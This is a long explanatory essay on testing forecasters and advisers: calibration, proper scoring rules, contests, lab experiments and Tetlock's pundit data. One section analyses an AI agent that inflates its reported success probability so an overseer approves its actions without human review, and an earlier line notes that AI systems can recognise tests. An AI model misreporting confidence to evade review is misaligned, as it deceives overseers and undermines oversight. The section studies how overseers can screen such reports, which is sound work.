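*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) changes the definition of an expert from someone who already knows the probabilities to someone who can find them out. Under the first definition, any contract that is based on one adviser's forecasts and acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to every charlatan. The second definition makes screening possible. In the paper's example, there are two possible outcomes and two models of the world, each giving a different outcome a 3/4 chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model three times in four. The adviser receives a fee, names the outcome she thinks less likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

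Suppose the fee is £350, the penalty is £800 and the study costs £30. An expert who does the study can cut her risk of the penalty to 3/8, so she expects to make £20. A charlatan who thinks both models are equally likely puts his risk at 1/2, expects to lose £50 and declines. A charlatan who is sure of one model puts his risk at 1/4, expects to make £150 and signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract of this type deters every charlatan, and in this example it fails to deter the overconfident ones.

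### What this means for a real track record

The theorems guarantee that an ignorant forecaster can pass even if outcomes are chosen to make her fail, but she needs to know the test (which matters for AI systems that can recognize one) and to see each outcome before her next forecast. An adviser who makes one forecast a month would need 83 years to make the 1,000 forecasts in Hart's example. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that, for tests in general, the proofs do not show how to construct the cheating strategy. The strategy can also require far more computation than the test. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a quick test, due to Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem hard enough that commercial encryption depends on it. Real advisers who want to look calibrated have easier methods, such as repeating the base rate or blurring.

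None of these methods provides discrimination. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) argue that expertise lies in "refinement" (uncertainty minus resolution, in the terms used earlier), the part of the Brier score that remains after removing calibration error.

A client can correct poor calibration himself. If events happen 60% of the time when an adviser says 90%, he can read her "90%" as 60%. Foster and Hart prove that a simple version of this, which replaces each forecast with the average outcome on the past occasions when she gave it, eventually brings the Brier score down to her refinement score or lower. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) extends the result to many other proper scoring rules. This correction doesn't help with an adviser who says 40% about everything, because her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

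So calibration alone proves little, but Sandroni's theorem does not rule out every test. It covers only tests that a truthful expert is likely to pass whatever the world is like, even if the events are coin tosses and the true probability is always 50%. A client who requires a Brier score clearly better than the base rate's would reject the truthful expert on coin tosses, so the theorem does not apply to his test. The requirement is unfair to honest experts on unpredictable subjects, but they could not have helped him choose between investments anyway.

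## Scoring rules in theory and what makes them fail

A client who judges advisers by their Brier scores also influences what they tell him, because an adviser who cares about her score will report whatever she expects to score best. Under the Brier score, that is her honest opinion, but she may report something else if she can also gain from the report in another way.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

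Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and she reports r. If the event happens, her penalty is (1 − r)², and if it does not, her penalty is r². Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

She cannot change the last term. The other term, (r − p)², is zero if she reports p and positive otherwise. Misreporting by 10 percentage points worsens her average score by 0.01, and misreporting by 20 points worsens it by 0.04.

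A scoring rule is "proper" if an honest report gives the best expected score, and "strictly proper" if every other report gives a worse one. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat false certainty. If a forecaster says 99% and is wrong, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 and the Brier penalty is 0.98. At 99.9%, the penalties are 6.9 and 0.998, and at 100% they are infinity and 1.

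A rule that penalizes the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, can look just as reasonable and still reward exaggeration. The table gives the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance.

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
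| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

Under the plain gap, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not should claim to be certain of it.

Brier found one proper scoring rule, and Leonard Savage described the whole family in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery generalized Savage's result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 report that became a standard journal article in 2007. They trace the idea to Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

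Savage's result is easiest to see as a graph. Subtracting the Brier penalty from 1 turns it into a reward. An honest forecaster's expected reward, plotted against her belief, forms a bowl-shaped (convex) curve, with a height of 1 at beliefs of 0% and 100% and 0.75 at 50%. If she reports 70% whatever she believes, her expected reward is a straight line that touches the curve at 70% and lies below it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the curve is what she expects to lose by reporting 70% when she believes something else. Any convex curve yields a proper rule in this way, and, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule comes from such a curve.

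There are therefore infinitely many proper rules, and they can rank forecasters differently. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 51% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90%. Under the spherical score, another proper rule, the 90% forecast has the better expected score.

Clients should compare an adviser's score with the base rate's, but doing this by division can also make a proper rule reward misreporting. Meteorologists often use a "skill score", which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Suppose the reference forecast for a single day is a 30% chance of rain. Its penalty is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Dividing by these penalties makes an error on a dry day count more than five times as much as the same error on a rainy day, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% should say about 16%.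 Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper for this reason, though for the Brier version the gain from misreporting shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate. Subtracting the reference's score keeps the rule proper, because the forecaster can't affect that score.

### Prizes for the top scorer

Brier warned that a forecaster who tried to beat the score by writing down only zeros and ones would be fooling himself. He was right about the average score, but such extreme forecasts can improve the chance of winning a contest that rewards only the best score.

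Suppose three forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the best score, and all believe an event has probability 0.7. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a one-third chance of the prize. If one reports 0.8 instead, she has the best score whenever the event happens, so she wins with probability 0.7, while her expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.01.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who care about their scores but also want to beat a rival. They should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. A client who understands the rivalry can correct for this, but one who treats the reported probabilities as the forecasters' true beliefs will be overconfident.

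The prize may also go to a worse forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win, even though she is by far the best forecaster of the three.

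*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that asking more questions does not always solve the problem, even though it should make luck matter less. A forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to be too cautious in order to protect the lead.

Suppose a contest has 30 independent questions, each with one outcome that has a 70% chance. One forecaster knows which outcome that is, and her only rival says 50% every time. If she honestly says 70%, she stays ahead as long as fewer than 12 questions have the less likely outcome. If she says 60%, she stays ahead with up to 13. This raises her chance of winning from 88% to 96% (counting a tie as half a win), although it worsens her expected Brier score.

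Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging can remain worthwhile however many questions there are. In one case, the true chances are 90% or 10% and the contest has at least 32 questions. Against uninformed rivals who report roughly what they believe, the informed forecaster does better by saying 70% and 30% than by staying close to the truth. A more encouraging result is that two contestants both report roughly what they believe if they are unsure enough about each other's ability and about the outcomes. Such uncertainty is more plausible in a contest of moderate length, because a very long one makes it obvious who is better.

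### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks its winner without any randomness. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others)

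where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who used it to set payments between forecasters. Since a forecaster cannot change her rivals' scores, she maximizes her chance of the prize by maximizing her own expected score.

With the lottery, the forecaster in the three-person example who says 0.8 has a 35% chance of winning if the event happens and a 28.3% chance if it does not. Her overall chance is 33.0%, slightly below the 33.3% she would get by being honest. The lottery therefore removes her incentive to exaggerate but gives her only a very small incentive to be honest.

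A lottery leaves much of the result to luck. On a single event with n forecasters, even a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all perfectly wrong has only a 2/n chance of winning, or 2% in a field of 100. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent, and the forecasters treat them as independent, this gives them an incentive to report honestly and identifies the best forecaster given enough questions.

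Identifying the best forecaster by lottery can take a very large number of questions. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes with 99 hopeless ones over 100 questions. She can expect to win two lotteries, but at least one of the others will probably win four or more. The original analysis required about a million questions to guarantee a nearly optimal choice among 100 forecasters. A tighter analysis by Frongillo and colleagues shows that the number of questions needed for n forecasters grows as n log n, roughly in line with the number of forecasters. In an ordinary contest with honest entrants, it would grow only as log n.

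They also propose a compromise, borrowed from machine learning, in which a small change in a forecaster's score changes her chance of winning only slightly. Forecasters may still distort their reports, but only within a limit the organizer can set, and the number of questions required again grows only with log n. For most organizers, this looks more practical than ensuring exact honesty by making the prize depend heavily on chance. Paying every forecaster according to her own score would be simpler still, but Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer.

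### When the client acts on the report

An adviser may care less about a prize than about what the client does with the forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, a relative of the hall's owner, for the chance of rain.

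Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. The forecaster believes the chance is 40%, but he would accept a Brier penalty 0.05 higher to get the hall rented. Saying 50% raises his expected penalty by only 0.01, so he says 50%.

Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's pay so that his pay and his private benefit together form a proper scoring rule. The mayor could pay him by the Brier score and deduct 0.05 whenever she rents the hall. He would then gain nothing from the rental and could not expect to gain by misreporting. But she has to know what the rental is worth to him. If she knows it only roughly, the scheme can limit how far the forecaster will misreport and how much worse her decision will be, but it cannot guarantee honesty.

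Deductions are not always possible. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed, while an overseer decides whether the action may go ahead without human review. Training has already fixed how much the agent gains from accuracy and from approval, and the overseer can choose only which reports to approve.

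Suppose success is worth 1 to the overseer, failure is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0, so she breaks even at a success probability of 0.5. Approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in Brier units. If she approves every report of 0.5 or more, an agent with an estimate of 0.35 will report 0.5, because this raises its expected penalty by only 0.15² = 0.0225. By the same calculation, every agent with an estimate above 0.3 will be approved.

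She should set the bar at 0.7 instead. An agent at the break-even point would have to exaggerate by 0.2 to reach it. That would lower the agent's expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, which is exactly what the agent gains from approval.

| Agent's estimate | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.35 | refused |
| 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.45 | refused |
| 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.70 | approved |
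| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | approved |
| 0.80 | not needed | 0.80 | approved |

The overseer approves exactly the agents she would have approved if she could see their estimates. In general, the bar under the Brier score is the break-even probability plus the square root of the value of approval. The bar is in a different place under other strictly proper rules. For example, it is about 0.64 under the logarithmic score if approval is worth 0.04 on that score's scale. The bar does not depend on how many good and bad proposals the overseer expects.

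The bar can also be gradual. In this example she could refuse reports below 0.6, approve those from 0.7 upwards, and approve those in between with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a gentler slope than this would make some decisions wrong, though the loss is very small if the slope is only slightly too gentle.

The reports are still false. Every agent with an estimate between 0.5 and 0.7 reports 0.7, and nobody can recover the original numbers. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their model, any approval rule that sorts the agents correctly gives some of them a reason to misreport. This matters if a doctor reads the number as a risk estimate, an insurer uses it to set a premium, or someone averages it with other forecasts, but not if the overseer only uses it to say yes or no.

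The overseer also needs to know her own break-even probability, the scoring rule, and how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. Training determines this last quantity, and she may only be able to estimate it. If approval is really worth 0.09, a bar of 0.7 lets through every agent with an estimate above 0.4. If it is worth only 0.01, agents with estimates between 0.5 and 0.6 will not find it worthwhile to exaggerate, and she will wrongly refuse them. Checking outcomes can expose exaggeration, but a small exaggeration, like a small edge in skill, takes many outcomes to detect.

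If the agent values approval enough, no approval threshold will screen out bad proposals. Exaggerating from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.25 to the expected Brier penalty, so an agent that values approval at 0.5 would claim certainty even when its estimate is well below the break-even point of 0.5. The overseer could respond by approving a random half of the reports of 100%. This halves the expected value of claiming certainty and moves the agent's cutoff back to 0.5, but she loses half of the good proposals. The logarithmic score avoids the problem because claiming certainty without being certain carries an infinite expected penalty.

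The model covers a single decision by an agent that calculates its best report exactly. An overseer who deals with the same agent repeatedly might restore some honesty by threatening to withdraw its autonomy after bad forecasts, but Lovén and Tarkoma leave that case open.

### Outcomes, motives and influence

A scoring rule works only if the outcome becomes known while the score still matters to the forecaster. An adviser who retires in 2030 has little reason to be careful with a forecast about 2050. Sometimes the client's decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome. If an adviser gives a project a 5% chance of success and the client cancels it, nobody will find out whether she was right, so she can get a rival's project cancelled without risking her score. Lovén and Tarkoma cite a result by Chen and colleagues that strict honesty in such cases requires the client to give every option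 some chance of being chosen, even those with poor forecasts. Few clients would agree to that when the stakes are high.

The forecaster must also care about her expected score, and about nothing else that depends on her report. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves that honest reporting is the best strategy under a family of scoring rules that an overseer might use for AI, but it excludes agents with other incentives. Paying in money can also distort reports if the forecaster dislikes risk. Suppose a client pays £100 times 1 minus the Brier penalty, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her pay. If she believes 70%, she does best to report about 65%, which makes her pay less variable. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) concludes that a client has to know a forecaster's attitude to uncertainty before he can use a proper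 rule to learn her beliefs. Paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize removes the part of the problem that comes from how she values money, since she then only wants the best chance of winning.

Small side benefits matter because the Brier penalty for a small lie is small. At £1,000 per point of Brier score, misreporting a probability by 5 percentage points costs an expected £2.50. An adviser who gets even a modest commission when the client says yes will often gain more than that by lying.

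Finally, the forecaster must not be able to influence the outcome. An adviser who runs the project she is forecasting can get a perfect score by predicting failure and then causing it. Boutilier mentions work by Shi and colleagues on experts who can do this after they report. A forecast can also change the outcome without any bad intent. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of a flood and the city prevents it by strengthening its dam, she gets a penalty of 0.81 even though her warning was useful.

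## Laboratory experiments on choosing a human adviser

A scoring rule rewards honest advice only if someone scores it, and most clients don't. Psychologists and economists have used laboratory experiments to study how people choose advisers. In the laboratory, the experimenter can make an adviser sound more confident without making him more accurate. Outside it, confidence and accuracy often go together, so a client who follows the more confident adviser may be reasoning sensibly.

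### Confidence sells

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. They always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, and both were right on 18 of them. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was 15 percentage points more confident, giving an 80% chance where the first gave 65%. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. His confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought he had made. Price and Stone attribute both results to the confidence heuristic, meaning that the students took his confidence as a sign of competence.

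The students saw how the stocks did, but this didn't help the moderate adviser much. Suppose he says 75% for every stock, his rival says 90%, and both get 18 of 24 right. The rival is closer to the outcome on those 18 stocks and further off on the other six, but those six errors are large enough to give him the worse Brier score (0.21 against 0.19). A student who asks which adviser came closer more often will pick the overconfident rival. By the standards used earlier to tell skill from coin-flipping, she would need about 200 stocks to show that the moderate adviser is better.

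In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), participants acted as advisers and tried to sell their advice. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and they were more overconfident when they competed for buyers than when each was paired with one customer. A press account quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* appears to describe the same work. In that account, volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was, but not which weights he favored. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advice became more precise as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong,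 but their preference for confident advisers was stronger.

Advisers seem to know that clients favor confidence. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes experiments by Hertz and colleagues in which two advisers competed to influence a client. Advisers overstated their confidence more when the client had just chosen their rival. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers may knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to gain from it or to lose by admitting doubt. Van Zant, whose work they cite, found that advisers overstate their confidence even when they are punished for it. If so, many advisers may continue to do it even if clients stop rewarding it.

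### What feedback changes

A rival account, the calibration hypothesis, holds that advisers earn credibility by being confident only when they are right. It comes from experiments in which Tenney and colleagues showed people hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to a hesitant one. On this view, people presume an adviser is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. The two accounts therefore predict the same choice when people don't know how accurate an adviser is, and differ only once they find out.

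In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested both accounts by asking participants to estimate people's weight from photographs. In the first study, 184 participants, mostly students, assigned probabilities to ten-pound weight ranges, then revised them after hearing from a fictional adviser. They earned lottery tickets for $100 prizes based on a quadratic scoring rule similar to Brier's. The adviser named one range with either about 95% or about 30% confidence. For the first five photographs, he was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the true weight after each one. At the end, they rated his credibility from 1 to 5.

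| Adviser's confidence | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate ones less credible, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. It had no clear effect on how far participants followed the advice. They moved their estimates 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's answer and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's. So feedback reversed the effect of confidence on inaccurate advisers' credibility, but only removed its effect on their influence.

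The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants learned how far off the adviser had been. Some were told after each photograph, some were never told, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's answer.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
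|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| One ticket each time | 77% | 54% |

With free feedback, the difference in how closely people followed confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback the difference was large, but it is reasonable to follow an adviser who claims 95% confidence more closely than one who claims 30% if their stated confidence is all one knows about them.

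When participants had to pay for feedback, only 44% ever bought any. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, so an adviser who bluffs is less likely to be caught. Participants who never paid moved 83% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 42% of the way towards that of unconfident ones. Among those who paid, the adviser's confidence made no difference, but participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with. Declining to pay may have been reasonable, since feedback cost a ticket, which was half of the most a participant could earn on a photograph.

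Easily obtained, prompt feedback thus largely determines which account holds. But Price and Stone's students had such feedback and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that those students paid less attention, because they made no estimates of their own and apparently had no money at stake, and that 15 points of extra confidence may have been too little to notice. The Brier score supports the second explanation. In the example with 24 stocks, overclaiming worsens the score by about 0.02 per forecast, whereas being wrong at 95% instead of 30% worsens it by 0.81. With feedback, people detect gross overconfidence within five photographs, but milder overconfidence can go unnoticed for years.

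Even repeated feedback may not correct a client's opinion of an adviser. In a study described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants forecast the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisers who performed above, at or below chance. Participants dealt with each adviser many times but kept following the advice more than its accuracy justified. The researchers attribute this to overoptimistic first expectations and confirmation bias.

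Reputation can still restrain advisers who have a conflict of interest. In the experiments in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers gave little self-serving advice when clients could choose among them by reputation. Disclosing the conflict made matters worse, because advisers then biased their advice in ways clients found hard to detect.

### When doubt looks expert

Some clients distrust high confidence even before they see any results. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. The pattern appeared in forecasts about finance, products and sports.

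Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who make several predictions look more expert if their confidence varies. An adviser can even look more expert by lowering his average confidence, provided he varies it more. Varied confidence is a sensible cue, because forecasts must vary to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. But an ignorant adviser can also say 55% about one stock and 85% about another, and his lack of skill can be detected only by comparing his forecasts with the outcomes.

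Woo reviews other evidence that clients accept doubt where it is warranted. This includes earlier experiments by Gaertig and Simmons on sports results and stock prices, in which people did not mind advice given as a range of outcomes or in cautious words. But in five experiments of her own, Woo found that clients paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the type of uncertainty in the task.

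### Telling clients what they already believe

Clients who get no feedback can still compare advice with what they already know. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, showed how an adviser might exploit this. In their online experiment, 1,274 participants watched videos of two actors playing financial advisers who disagreed about paying off debt, diversifying investments, fund fees and merging retirement accounts. For each topic, participants chose between one adviser's correct advice and the other's incorrect advice, and they didn't learn the right answers until the end. They received about A$4 for completing the survey, and each correct choice earned an entry in a draw for A$50. The actors delivered the same scripts in a similar tone, and the order of topics and of good and bad advice varied between participants.

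The published version, *First Impressions Matter*, reports that participants more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad. This order works best if the adviser starts with an easy topic. A client who already knows she should pay off an expensive debt hears the adviser say so, and then trusts him more on a topic she can't judge. When the quality of the advice was unclear, participants also relied on a label, shown for a few seconds, identifying some advisers as Certified Financial Planners.

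*'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023) tested how people choose between an expert and an adviser who only repeats popular opinion. In the experiment, 600 people in England and Wales answered ten economics questions with two options each, earning £0.07 per correct answer. They also saw the answers of two computerized advisers. The "Expert" gave the answers on which academic economists agree. The "Populist" gave whichever answer most people had chosen in a pilot study, and was right on only four of the ten. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then picked one to answer on their behalf, which paid £3.15 for the Expert and £1.05 for the Populist.

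In the basic version of the experiment, only 32.5% of the 200 participants picked the Expert, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most chose the adviser who agreed with them more often. This was not irrational given what they believed. On six of the ten questions, their average confidence was at least 70%, although fewer than half of them were right. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated that if that confidence had been justified, only 57 of the 200 should have chosen the Expert.

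Another 200 participants also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. Since the Expert is always right, he must agree with a participant on exactly that number of questions. Someone who got five right, and who shares five answers with one adviser and seven with the other, can be certain that the adviser with five is the Expert. Only 42% chose the Expert, which overconfidence cannot explain because they knew their scores. The last 200 participants saw somebody else's answers and score, so their pride was not involved, and 34% chose the Expert.

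The choice of subject matters because the public and economists often disagree on these questions. If clients are usually right about a subject, an adviser who agrees with them probably is too. Agreement misleads clients when they know less than they think, which is also when they most need advice.

### Credentials, followings and politics

People give weight to sensible cues when they do not know what an adviser thinks. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 498 participants read short biographies of hypothetical experts on topics such as skincare, homelessness and stock investments. The details in the biographies varied independently, and the table gives each one's effect on trust in standard deviations.

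| Detail in the biography | Increase in trust |
|---|---|
| Long research experience on the topic | 0.54 |
| Relevant degree | 0.53 |
| Recognition from other scientists | 0.41 |
| Personal experience of the topic | 0.16 |
| Ivy League degree | 0.11 |
| Large social media following | 0.09 |

Having a following had a small effect, though reading about one in a biography may be a poor substitute for seeing a real audience. For experts on stocks, being a self-made multimillionaire counted as much as having a degree in finance instead of Classics. One good detail also improved participants' impression of the others. They thought that an expert with a relevant degree had studied the topic longer and attended a more prestigious university, regardless of what the biography said about either.

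When participants knew an expert's opinions, they still considered credentials but gave more weight to the opinions. In another study, 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Agreement with the participant's view affected trust more than twice as much as these qualifications did. Participants gave an average trust rating of 5.05 to an engineer who agreed with them and 4.01 to a medical researcher who disagreed. The bias was about equally strong among pro-choice and pro-life participants.

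People seem to be unaware of this preference or unwilling to admit it. Güngör and colleagues asked 208 other people what makes someone an expert, and these respondents did not rate political preferences as very relevant. But abortion is an extreme case, because people's disagreement about it is largely about values. A patient might reasonably ask whether a doctor shares her values before trusting his advice on abortion, but this would matter much less for advice on a broken wrist.

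### Experts who refuse help to look able

Experts also choose which cues to send. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) found that some experts gave up a useful tool to look better. The first experiment put 300 online participants into groups of three experts and three clients for 25 rounds. Clients had either a serious problem (40% of the time) or a minor one. One expert in each group diagnosed the problem correctly 75% of the time, and the other two 50%. Clients could recognize each expert from round to round but never learned which one was more accurate. Participants earned 60 cents for every 100 coins they made, plus $4.50 for taking part.

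After ten rounds, experts could pay 10 coins a round to raise their accuracy to as much as 90%, and their prices rose by the same amount. Clients saw who had paid. In one version, the payment improved the expert's own skill, and able and weak experts bought it about equally often. In the other, it covered the rental of an algorithmic decision aid, which the expert could ignore, and able experts were much less likely than weak ones to rent it.

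In a second experiment, experts reported how they thought clients would view the aid. The able experts who avoided it mostly expected clients to see it as a sign of low ability. When the market lasted only one more round, so experts had no future reputation to protect, able and weak experts rented the aid equally often.

The able experts' clients lost very little when those experts went without the aid. A client received 150 coins if the treatment worked. At the prices that gave experts no reason to cheat, the strong treatment cost 100 coins and the weak one 60. Missing a serious problem therefore cost the client 110 coins (150 lost, 40 saved on the treatment), and treating a minor problem too heavily cost 40. The average wrong diagnosis cost 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 40 = 68 coins. Cutting an able expert's error rate from 25% to 10% was worth about 10 coins per client, almost exactly what the aid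 added to the price. For a weak expert who followed his diagnosis, the aid was worth about 27 coins per client. Going without the aid was a fairly informative cue because it was more costly for weak experts. In a hospital where the tool also helped the best doctors a great deal, the same concern with appearances would harm patients more.

### Small stakes, short records and invented advisers

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. Choosing the wrong adviser in the economics quiz cost £2.10, and the prizes in the first weight-guessing study averaged $5 per person. Someone investing a pension has a stronger reason to check an adviser, but checking may also cost much more than a lottery ticket, the price that deterred most participants.

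The advisers' track records were also short and unusually clear. Participants judged advisers on five photographs, four financial topics or 24 stocks, and any feedback came almost immediately and showed clearly who had been wrong. An investor may wait years to learn whether advice was good, and her adviser can then blame a bad result on an unforeseeable event. This delay and ambiguity favor the confidence heuristic. But real clients can also ask former clients, get a second opinion or leave after a few bad years, which most of these experiments did not allow.

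Finally, many of the advisers were invented. Few real advisers would claim 95% confidence five times in a row and be wrong every time, and those who did would try to explain their errors. Sah and colleagues gave the advice in writing to exclude voice and manner, which may be a large part of how confident advisers persuade people. Radzevick and Moore used real participants as advisers, as did Erlei and Meub, but these participants had no careers to protect after the session. Researchers have since asked many of the same questions about AI advisers, whose confidence and manner are much easier to vary.

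## Field data on pundits, stock pickers and financial advisers

In field data, advisers' careers and clients' savings are at stake. Researchers cannot make a television pundit sound less certain to see how many people stop listening, but they can compare an adviser's following with how the advice turned out.

### Pundits

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts in politics and economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the experts divided ten points among them by how likely they thought each was. For example, economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and discrimination.

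Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000 predictions and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) about 29,000, while CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) gives 82,361. The difference is probably due to each question having three outcomes. A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, so the smaller figures seem to count questions answered and the larger one separate probabilities, which fits the term "probability estimates" in A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). The average expert answered roughly 100 questions, which is plenty for comparing large groups but, by the standards set out earlier, barely enough to rank one expert against another.

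As a group, the experts barely beat a strategy of giving each outcome a one-in-three chance, which Tetlock called a chimp. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates but much worse than statistical models that extrapolate from past figures. They were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. That error alone adds 0.04 to those forecasts' Brier score.

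The link between fame and inaccuracy is weaker than many retellings suggest. Louis Menand's review, quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, describes an inverse relationship between accuracy and renown, but Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports only a "mild negative correlation". It also reports that nothing in the experts' backgrounds, including education, experience and access to classified information, had a statistically significant link with accuracy. A client would therefore have gained little by avoiding famous experts, though she would have had no reason to seek them out. She should also have discounted their confidence, because LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* notes that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident.

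How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, such as free markets or environmental collapse. "Foxes" combine many ideas and are wary of grand theories. In the table, the average expert scores zero and higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Most elaborate statistical models | 0.07 |
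| Cautious extrapolation, case by case | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, and the most elaborate models' 47% on average.

Hedgehogs did worse on questions in their own field than on questions outside it. They also learned less from their mistakes than foxes did. Collins reports that after a surprise, hedgehogs changed their minds by 19% as much as Bayes' theorem required, and foxes by 59%. If an event should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog would have dropped to 74% and a typical fox to 62%.

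Posturing is not an obvious explanation, even though this looks like the behavior of the stubborn manager in Prendergast and Stole's model, who won't change course because he wants to seem well informed. Tetlock's experts were anonymous volunteers with no clients to impress. The link between prominence and overconfidence may instead come from the people who book the guests. Tetlock describes a producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who sees forces on both sides and expects little change. The producer can choose the first without knowing which expert is usually right.

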